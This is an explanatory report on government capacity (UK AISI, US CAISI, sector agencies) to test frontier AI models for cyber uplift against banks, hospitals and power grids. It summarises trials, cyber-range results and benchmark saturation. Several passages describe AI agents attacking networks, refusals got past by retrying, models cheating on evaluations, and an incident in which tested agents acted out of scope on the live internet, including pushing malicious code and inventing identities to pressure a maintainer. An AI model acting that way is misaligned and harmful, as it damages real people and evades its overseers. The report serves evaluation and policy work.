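# Which government bodies can test frontier AI models for cyber uplift against finance, health and energy systems

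## What a sector-specific cyber test requires

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The current ones can find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws, and work through long sequences of steps on a computer network with little supervision. Security teams use these abilities to repair systems, and attackers use them to break in. Governments therefore want to know, preferably before a developer releases a new model, how far it would help someone attack a bank, a hospital or an electricity grid. On 5 December 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation published a warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), about AI-enabled campaigns that had been hitting organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US federal term for AI.)

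Several kinds of public body might run the tests. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Signals-intelligence and cyber agencies employ skilled attackers, energy laboratories own industrial equipment, and financial and health authorities know the firms they supervise. Much of the American work has been secret since June 2026, so a body that has published no tests may still be able to run them.

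### Uplift and capability

Cyber uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can do a task with a model than with other available tools. Measuring it requires a comparison group of people who attempt the same task without the model. A capability evaluation has no such group because it tests what a model can do by itself. Most published results on AI and hacking are capability evaluations, but readers often mistake them for measurements of uplift.

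*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much an AI coding agent helps people attack a network and how well the agent attacks alone. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by their experience of penetration testing (the authorised probing of a system for weaknesses), and gave each person eight hours to attack an identical network. One member of each pair could use the agent, and the other could not use any AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. When the same agent attacked alone, it collected 22 security findings, and its severity-weighted score of 76 was higher than the assisted group's average of 66, but it never gained a foothold on an internal machine. The solo run alone could have justified a high rating for the agent's findings or a low one for its failure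 to get inside, but it would not have shown that the agent more than quadrupled the share of people who got inside. The solo result is also weaker evidence than the group comparison because it comes from a single run.

The research organisation RAND found contrary evidence in a randomised trial for AISI, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain of attacks, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

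Four weeks after that report appeared, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published a retest in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer autonomously, solved each of the challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The trial had measured how much the chatbots of 2025 helped people, but by April 2026 agents needed little human help.

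An uplift trial can therefore understate a danger when participants use the model badly. In a biology trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it but did worse than the models alone on many tests, perhaps because they relied on the models too little. A solo run understates the danger when a person's judgement would reveal a path that the agent misses, as in Yu and colleagues' network. A government needs both kinds of test to get a dependable answer.

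### Puzzles, ranges and trials

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. A computer can check the answer, so testers can easily run many attempts and compare models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which its developer Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of those before April 2025. But a puzzle isolates one skill. It has a fixed goal and a guaranteed solution, whereas an intruder in a real network must choose targets, decide which leads deserve more time, and chain dozens of steps.

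A cyber range is a simulated network on which people can safely practise and measure attacks, including the chaining of steps. Ranges vary a good deal in realism. AISI cautions that its own have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one shows only that a model can attack a weakly defended network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with eight ranges containing 156 internal machines. Some of the ranges include decoys and host defences, and the test also covers 15 real web applications. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the range tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks; with more concrete hints, it completed 46.3% and 33.0%. The systems also triggered decoys and left signs that a defender could notice. These scores date from June 2026 and are best treated as a minimum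 for newer models.

Range results also depend on the token budget, the amount of text a model may process in one attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A poor score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

Only a human uplift trial measures uplift directly. The researchers give the model to one group of people, withhold it from a control group, and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such trials, in fields from biosecurity to software engineering, and came away with a long list of troubles:

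- Real attackers do not volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them.
- People in the control group can open a chatbot on their own phones, which a patient in a drug trial cannot do with an unapproved medicine.
- A developer can change the model silently halfway through the study.
- When the next model comes out, the researchers cannot simply rerun the trial. They have to recruit new people.

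One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried most about the laboratory setting being artificial: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A trial also tests only one or two routes of attack, so a null result doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

All of these methods produce different results depending on whether the developer's filters are on. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests to get past them. A test with the filters on therefore measures what an ordinary customer could extract. Safeguards-disabled access means testing a model with the blocking filters switched off, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. This shows what is available to someone who has learned to evade the filters or has stolen the model. Governments have some access of this kind.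 NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

### How fast the generic tests are wearing out

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks, measured in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's test suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the measure.

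Public benchmarks are also running out of room to measure stronger models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview had essentially exhausted two standard benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, and CyberGym, which asks models to trigger 1,507 historical software flaws. Newer exploit-writing benchmarks could still distinguish between strong models, but Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the top models still had room to improve.

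In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, calling the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has an interest in that verdict, but the Stanford AI Index, which does not, warned in 2026 that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." US agencies were then working towards an August deadline for their own classified benchmark.

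AISI and Sperisen et al. both conclude that the next tests need defenders who watch the network and respond. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A testing body should expect to pay to rebuild its environments every few months.

### Where the harm lies in each sector

Better generic tests still wouldn't show how much a model helps an attacker against a particular sector. A sector-specific test runs against the software, equipment and procedures of one industry. It is useful because harm in a bank, a hospital and a power company results from quite different chains of events.

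The most valuable targets in a bank are the systems that move money and the ledgers that record it. Many large banks keep those ledgers on central computers called mainframes, and a typical cyber range does not include their operating systems or programming languages. *CyberAId* (2026), a paper on the defence of European financial firms, lists payment fraud that stays below detection thresholds, manipulation of trading platforms, and compromise through a firm's thousands of outside connections. Harm can mean stolen money, false balances or a halt in payments, and it can spread between banks. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models an attack on an AI supplier that several banks share. The attacker may knock out the service, tamper with the supplier's AI model or steal data. In the paper, each of these impairs operations at the client banks, which are also linked by what they owe one another.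 A test on a copy of one bank's network would miss the damage that spreads to other banks.

Hospitals rely on patient records and many networked devices, such as infusion pumps, monitors and scanners. The devices stay in service for many years, often on operating systems that vendors no longer update, and staff cannot take them offline for repairs while patients depend on them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread among Windows computers in British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and the hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The relevant harms are delayed treatment, wrong doses and altered records. Theft of records harms privacy but does not interrupt care. The number of computers an attacker takes over is a poor measure of these harms, because a ward with good paper procedures can manage without computers for a day, but losing the only scanner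 for stroke patients is an emergency within the hour.

A grid operator has office computers and also operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as turbines, pumps and breakers. An attacker usually enters through the office computers and then has to find a way into the OT. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attempt to do this in January 2026 at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos, which sells industrial security, had access to more than 350 of the attacker's files. The intruder showed no real knowledge of OT. Anthropic's Claude, which did most of the technical work, identified a server linking the office and industrial networks as a valuable target and ran a large automated password-guessing attack on it. The attack failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the controllers.

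*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what would have happened on the other side. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment in a continuous loop. The researchers connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated processes such as a heated vessel or a set of linked tanks. They gave five AI models network access to a controller, 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, a model had to push the process into a dangerous state and hold it there for 30 seconds.

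Seventy-five of the 240 runs succeeded. In 98 runs the model never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62 it changed a value that the process used but did not cause the sustained damage. In the heating task, for example, the model had to keep the temperature above 130°C, but a safety trip forced the vessel to cool if it went above 135°C. A tester who counted any write to the controller as a success would have counted those 62 runs as successful attacks.

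Results also varied by make of equipment. On the Beckhoff controller, the models recognised the right service in all 60 runs but got a valid reading in only 12. Overall, GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. These figures cover only the last stage of an attack, because the models could already reach the controller when each run began. The test also used a simulated tank, which differs considerably from a substation. In a real grid, harm would mean customers without power, wrecked equipment or injured workers.

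A reasonable argument against sector-specific testing, or at least against too much of it, is that much of an attack is the same in every sector. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) asked finance specialists how their sector uses AI, and several of the most frequent answers, including cyber defence, were not particular to finance. Dragos likewise found only familiar methods in the Mexican intrusion. A good generic range can probably show a government most of what it needs to know about how an attacker gets in and moves around, but not whether the intruder could then falsify a payment, alter a dose or hold a breaker open. The controller experiments suggest that success at that stage varies widely with the model and the equipment.

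### Five requirements

A body that wants to test a frontier model against one of these sectors needs five things.

1. *Access to the model.* The testers need it before release if the result is to influence the release. They also need a version without filters, a promise that the developer will not alter it during the test, and a token budget large enough to represent a well-funded attacker.
2. *Skilled attackers.* Someone has to design the attack paths, serve as the human comparison, and notice when a model fails because of a fault in the set-up. For OT and medical devices these people must know the equipment as well as the hacking.
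3. *A realistic sector environment.* This means the industry's own software, hardware and procedures, with defenders at work, and it should be a copy. In Yu and colleagues' study 15 of the 20 people with AI strayed at least once onto machines outside the permitted scope, against two of the 20 without it. On a live hospital network that would be dangerous.
4. *Clearances.* Details of how a grid or a payment system fails are often secret, and so is intelligence about the people who attack them. A successful test is itself a set of instructions. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three will probably never appear in public, for commercial or security reasons.
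5. *A mandate with money.* The body needs the legal task of testing, so that companies and other agencies cooperate, and a budget that recurs, since the tests go out of date so quickly.

The requirement for skilled attackers is harder to meet than it looks, and some arithmetic shows why. The following example is invented. A ministry wants to know whether a new model helps novices cross from the office network of an imaginary electricity distributor into its control network within eight hours. It expects 20% of novices to manage this without the model, and it would be alarmed if the model raised the figure to 50%. It accepts the usual error rates: a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an 80% chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.50 and their average p = 0.35, the standard formula for the size of each group is

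n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to about 38.5. The ministry needs 39 people in each group, or 78 in all.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a jump from 15% to 65%, the gap Yu and colleagues observed, takes only 14 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 38%, equal to the 18 points RAND's novices gained, takes about 99 per group. RAND had 157 participants in total and divided them by skill, which may be why its estimates were mostly inconclusive.

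If the ministry's main worry is that the model might help attackers who already know industrial control or hospital systems, all 78 participants must be specialists, who are harder to find than novices. Few of them know how to attack such equipment, and fewer still hold a clearance. At eight hours each, the test would take 624 hours of specialist time. If the ministry owns only one hardware rig, testing would take 78 working days, and the developer may well update the model in that time. Ten specialists per group is more plausible, but by the same formula a test that size could detect only a rise from 20% to about 80%, and the formula is a rough guide for such small groups.

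The ministry could get by with fewer participants if it matched them in pairs, scored partial progress instead of plain success or failure, or had the same people do some tasks with the model and others without. It could also drop the comparison, run a capability evaluation, and ask a few experts to judge how much the result would help an attacker. Most bodies will probably do this where specialists are scarce. Even AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks in its puzzle suite. Bodies that drop the comparison should report the result as capability, not uplift.

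### The American sector agencies

The mandate is easiest to trace in the United States, which assigns one federal department, called the sector risk management agency, to lead on the security of each critical infrastructure sector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the system, lists the Department of Energy for energy and the Treasury for financial services in its *Sector Risk Management Agencies*. The Department of Health and Human Services has the role for healthcare, and Federal News Network's 2024 coverage of the system names all three departments. Congress put the role into law on 1 January 2021, in section 9002 of that fiscal year's defence authorisation act. The provision, now section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Sector Risk Management Agencies*), requires each agency to give owners and operators "specialized sector-specific expertise"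 and to support the sector's programmes. Neither duty mentions testing AI models, though a department could argue that expertise on a new threat includes measuring it. The arrangement may change. *Critical Infrastructure* (Humphreys, 2026), a report for Congress, sets out a choice between rebuilding the legal framework for partnership with industry and transferring core functions to the states.

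## The UK AI Security Institute and its industrial control range

The UK AI Security Institute has published more about testing models for hacking ability than any other government body. One of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, includes industrial controls, so results from it are relevant to the energy sector as well as to office computers.

### Mandate, access and money

The British government launched AISI at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was still part of that department in August 2026, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists testing advanced models, before and after release, as one of AISI's three core functions. At the launch, the government argued that it could not make good AI policy without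 understanding the technology better. AISI's job is therefore to supply evidence about AI in general, and it has no special responsibility for banks, hospitals or power companies.

AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, Country News reported. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a wider collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A developer can decline to take part or deliver a model too late for the results to matter. In practice, AISI has had early and deep access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before the public release, and it can switch off the classifiers (filters that detect and block hacking requests) in the models it tests.

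Few public figures are available on AISI's staff and budget. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and put its technical team at more than 30 that May. In February 2026 it announced £27 million for the Alignment Project, a grant programme with outside partners, but that money pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI's posts on Mythos Preview, time horizons and open-weight models give no headcount or budget for the cyber team. AISI gets some of its expertise from contractors. The American security company SpecterOps sells ready-made and custom networks for AI testing, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* carries a note from AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. AISI could presumably buy a hospital or payments range in the same way, if it could find a contractor who knew those systems.

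AISI runs the published tests, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes advice to businesses based partly on AISI's findings. AISI also consulted the NCSC on the harder ranges built since April 2026, and NCSC staff helped review the security architecture of the newest one. The two bodies have also written jointly about defence, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises their work on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response to an attack.

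The NCSC appears to have published no frontier-model tests of its own. It could well run them in secret, since it is part of an intelligence agency and has the expertise to judge an attack. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are particularly able to bring national-security information into their tests. How much of that information reaches AISI's ranges through the NCSC is not public.

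### Short tasks and time horizons

AISI's narrow suite has 96 self-contained hacking tasks. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. For comparisons over several years AISI uses a subset of 70, whose four levels AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes:

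| Level | Typical person who could solve the task | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks is an average over five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt.

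AISI's doubling times measure how fast the time horizon grows, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI plots the horizons of the best models by date and fits an exponential curve. The November 2025 estimate of one doubling every eight months implies that the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, while the February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months implies nearly sixfold growth.

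At that faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview, which solved AISI's eight-hour tasks, came out roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model at the time, so the comparison exaggerates the jump. AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark a new trend.

The estimates have several weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledges. Experts attempted only a little over a third of the tasks against the clock, and the other task lengths are expert guesses. The curve is based on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the pre-Mythos estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The simple agent set-up and the token limit both hold scores down. Cheating can raise them, because a model that reaches an answer by a shortcut can get credit for a skill it did not use, and AISI reported in July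 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Data from the research non-profit METR give some independent support for fast growth. AISI calculates from them that time horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. The evidence for fast growth is good, but the exact rate is uncertain. None of the evidence concerns a particular industry, because the suite consists of generic computing puzzles.

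### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began building whole networks. Most cybersecurity puzzles run on Linux servers in a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other. They contain few false trails and hardly any monitoring, and they do not test whether an attacker can steal data unnoticed or cause physical effects. Existing ranges were also unsuitable, as many were training courses for people, each built around one weakness. Ghanem suggests that good copies of real networks are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real ones.

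AISI uses powerful servers to run many virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers). The designers can mix Windows with other operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install old software safely. For industrial systems, Ghanem described emulating part of the controller hardware to see whether an agent could affect it.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four separate segments. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range does not test breaking in. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, but an attacker must get through ordinary office-type systems before reaching the industrial ones.

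In April 2026 AISI reported on an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) of Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections, so the result does not show how well it can attack industrial equipment.

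A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimates, so a government that tests only one checkpoint may miss an important gain.

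### What ten attempts can support

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson method is a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit a small number of trials. With n attempts, an observed success rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%.

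| Model | Range | Solved | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. If both were equally good at The Last Ones and completed it nine times between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions about 37% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but the completion counts don't establish it. Average steps completed is a better basis for comparing models because it reflects how far each attempt got.

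The exact success rate may matter less to an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 97%, and even at 11% it is over two in three. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true in these ranges. In a company with watchful staff, a clumsy first attempt could well end the campaign.

The three successes on Cooling Tower show that in spring 2026 a model could, without human help, complete an attack on at least one simulated network with industrial controls. Neither the 30% success rate nor its Wilson interval of 11% to 60% can be applied to a real power station, because the interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts on the same range. Results from one range can't be used to estimate how much industrial sites differ. Zhou and colleagues found in experiments on commercial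 controllers that the same models did much better against some manufacturers' equipment than others, which suggests that the differences are large.

AISI's caution about the lack of defenders and penalties applies to both ranges. Their designers also arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so a route to the goal exists. A real operator's systems may have no such route, or one that nobody has noticed.

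### Zero Energy, and the missing sectors

In April AISI said that it would move on to hardened ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the most important result since then. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range has nothing to do with power supply. The company's corporate, management and research sections each have their own system of user accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. The goal was administrative control of the research section, and AISI planted no route to it.

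GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the Wilson method, 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of 76% or more, so the small sample hardly weakens this result. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

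The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

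Zero Energy addresses the criticism about planted routes better than the criticism about defenders. The protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, so the method that lets AISI build varied networks made this one easier to attack. The software also lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The published results are a capability evaluation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although it has some experience of that kind of study through the RAND trial.

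AISI and SpecterOps needed five months to design, build and secure the network, and AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it between 10 and 13 November. The 12 runs took about 15 hours each, or some 185 hours in total, so they could fit into four days only if several copies of the network ran at once, which is easy to do in software. A sector test that depended on one set of physical breakers or infusion pumps would have to do the runs one after another, and would need more than a week even if nobody had to reset the equipment. Running the model cost only about $2,000 for all 12 runs.

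AISI's published list of its work up to late October 2026 contains no range based on a bank, a payment system or a hospital, and Zero Energy does not cover these either. The nearest thing to a finance test is a method for measuring how text-based models assist with three scenarios of fraud and cybercrime. This is useful for protecting people from fraud, but it does not involve breaking into a bank's systems. AISI would probably want help from the UK's financial supervisors to test that. AISI says it has built a series of harder ranges since April, and some may be unpublished. The public record therefore shows that AISI can test models against corporate networks and, to a limited degree, industrial ones. There is no public evidence of capacity to test them against finance or health systems, though AISI or the NCSC may have some in private.

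### How long the warning lasts

Testing a closed model also gives some indication of what open-weight models, which anyone can download, will soon be able to do. In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged by comparing them with older closed ones. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A later joint assessment with CAISI found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

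The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, block accounts or withdraw it. Refusals did little to slow the testers, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, AISI got past this by trying again. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost only about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was clearly weaker there.

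If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its April results between August and November 2026. AISI warns against such projections because nobody knew whether open-weight developers would reproduce such a large jump as quickly as the earlier, smaller ones. Still, a sector test that takes five months to build could easily use up all the time a hospital or grid operator had to act on the result.

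### When tested agents act on the live internet

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the agents had been acting on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and disclosed the incident in its *Incident Report* in August.

 

The test compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only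 human vigilance had prevented it.

These proportions are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Later agents found and used accounts and materials that one agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also switched off the developers' filters. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, a detail from AISI's technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the fault explains only part of the behaviour. The test had no live monitoring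 of its own, so the security team caught the problem through its general monitoring.

AISI has since promised three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, with fine-grained controls on what an agent can reach. Monitoring during the run should flag or block out-of-scope actions. Staff will also check beforehand that a task can be solved by the intended route. The router mistake in Zero Energy, four months later, shows how hard it is to get every detail of a large network right.

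Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The stakes are higher in tests on critical infrastructure. A realistic hospital or grid range would include links to equipment suppliers and remote maintenance services, and an agent that mistook a real supplier for part of the exercise could do serious damage.

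Testers can avoid the danger by simulating the agent's entire computer environment. AISI did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, using a tool in which language models generate the response to each command. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Simulation is a safe way to learn what an agent will try, but it is much less useful for learning whether an attack on a turbine controller would work, because a real controller might not respond as the simulated one does.

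## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, is the closest American equivalent to AISI. It tests models for hacking ability in much the same way, and in July 2026 the two institutes assessed a Chinese model together. CAISI has far less money than AISI, and the White House has reportedly intervened in its choice of director and in what it may publish.

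### Name, mandate and money

The Biden administration created the office as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The abbreviation "CAISSI" appeared in the trade press in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls the office "recently renamed". The change followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA's *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, updated November 2026) cites the same order for that agency's change of wording. The test reports of July 2026 use the older name, CAISI.

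The center is part of NIST, which develops standards and measurement methods but does not regulate companies. NIST's page describes the center as the main federal contact for AI companies on testing. It is meant to reach voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign models, and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and making biological or chemical weapons. NIST also lists departments and agencies that the center should work with to develop and run its evaluations. The list includes the Department of Energy but not the Treasury or the Department of Health and Human Services, though NIST does not present it as complete.

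No statute sets out these duties, so an administration can change them by instruction. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the office in law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Even $20 million would be a large increase. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's budget at $1.85 billion, so CAISI received about 0.5% of it. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised CAISI's total for 2026 to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimated that even a limited version of the office, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards,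 would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but gave no headcount for either. It said CAISI still had some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. CAISI's leadership has been less stable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, which the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). In August, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also CAISI's acting director.

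### Access to models

CAISI has much better access to models than its budget would suggest. The office signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the present administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, five of the leading American developers had agreed to let the government test models before release.

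According to NIST's (2026) slides for an advisory committee in March, CAISI's memoranda with its partners give it privileged access to models before and after release. Under the memoranda, CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence to help improve the developer's safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, because CAISI's staff would otherwise break them by trying to defeat the filters. A second kind of agreement gives CAISI access to private benchmarks and data held by outside bodies such as RAND, METR and Carnegie Mellon University.

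By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If it did them all after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. NIST did not break the figure down by subject or model, so it does not show how many evaluations concerned hacking. It also does not show how thorough they were, which could range from a short run of a standard benchmark to a study like AISI's work on Zero Energy.

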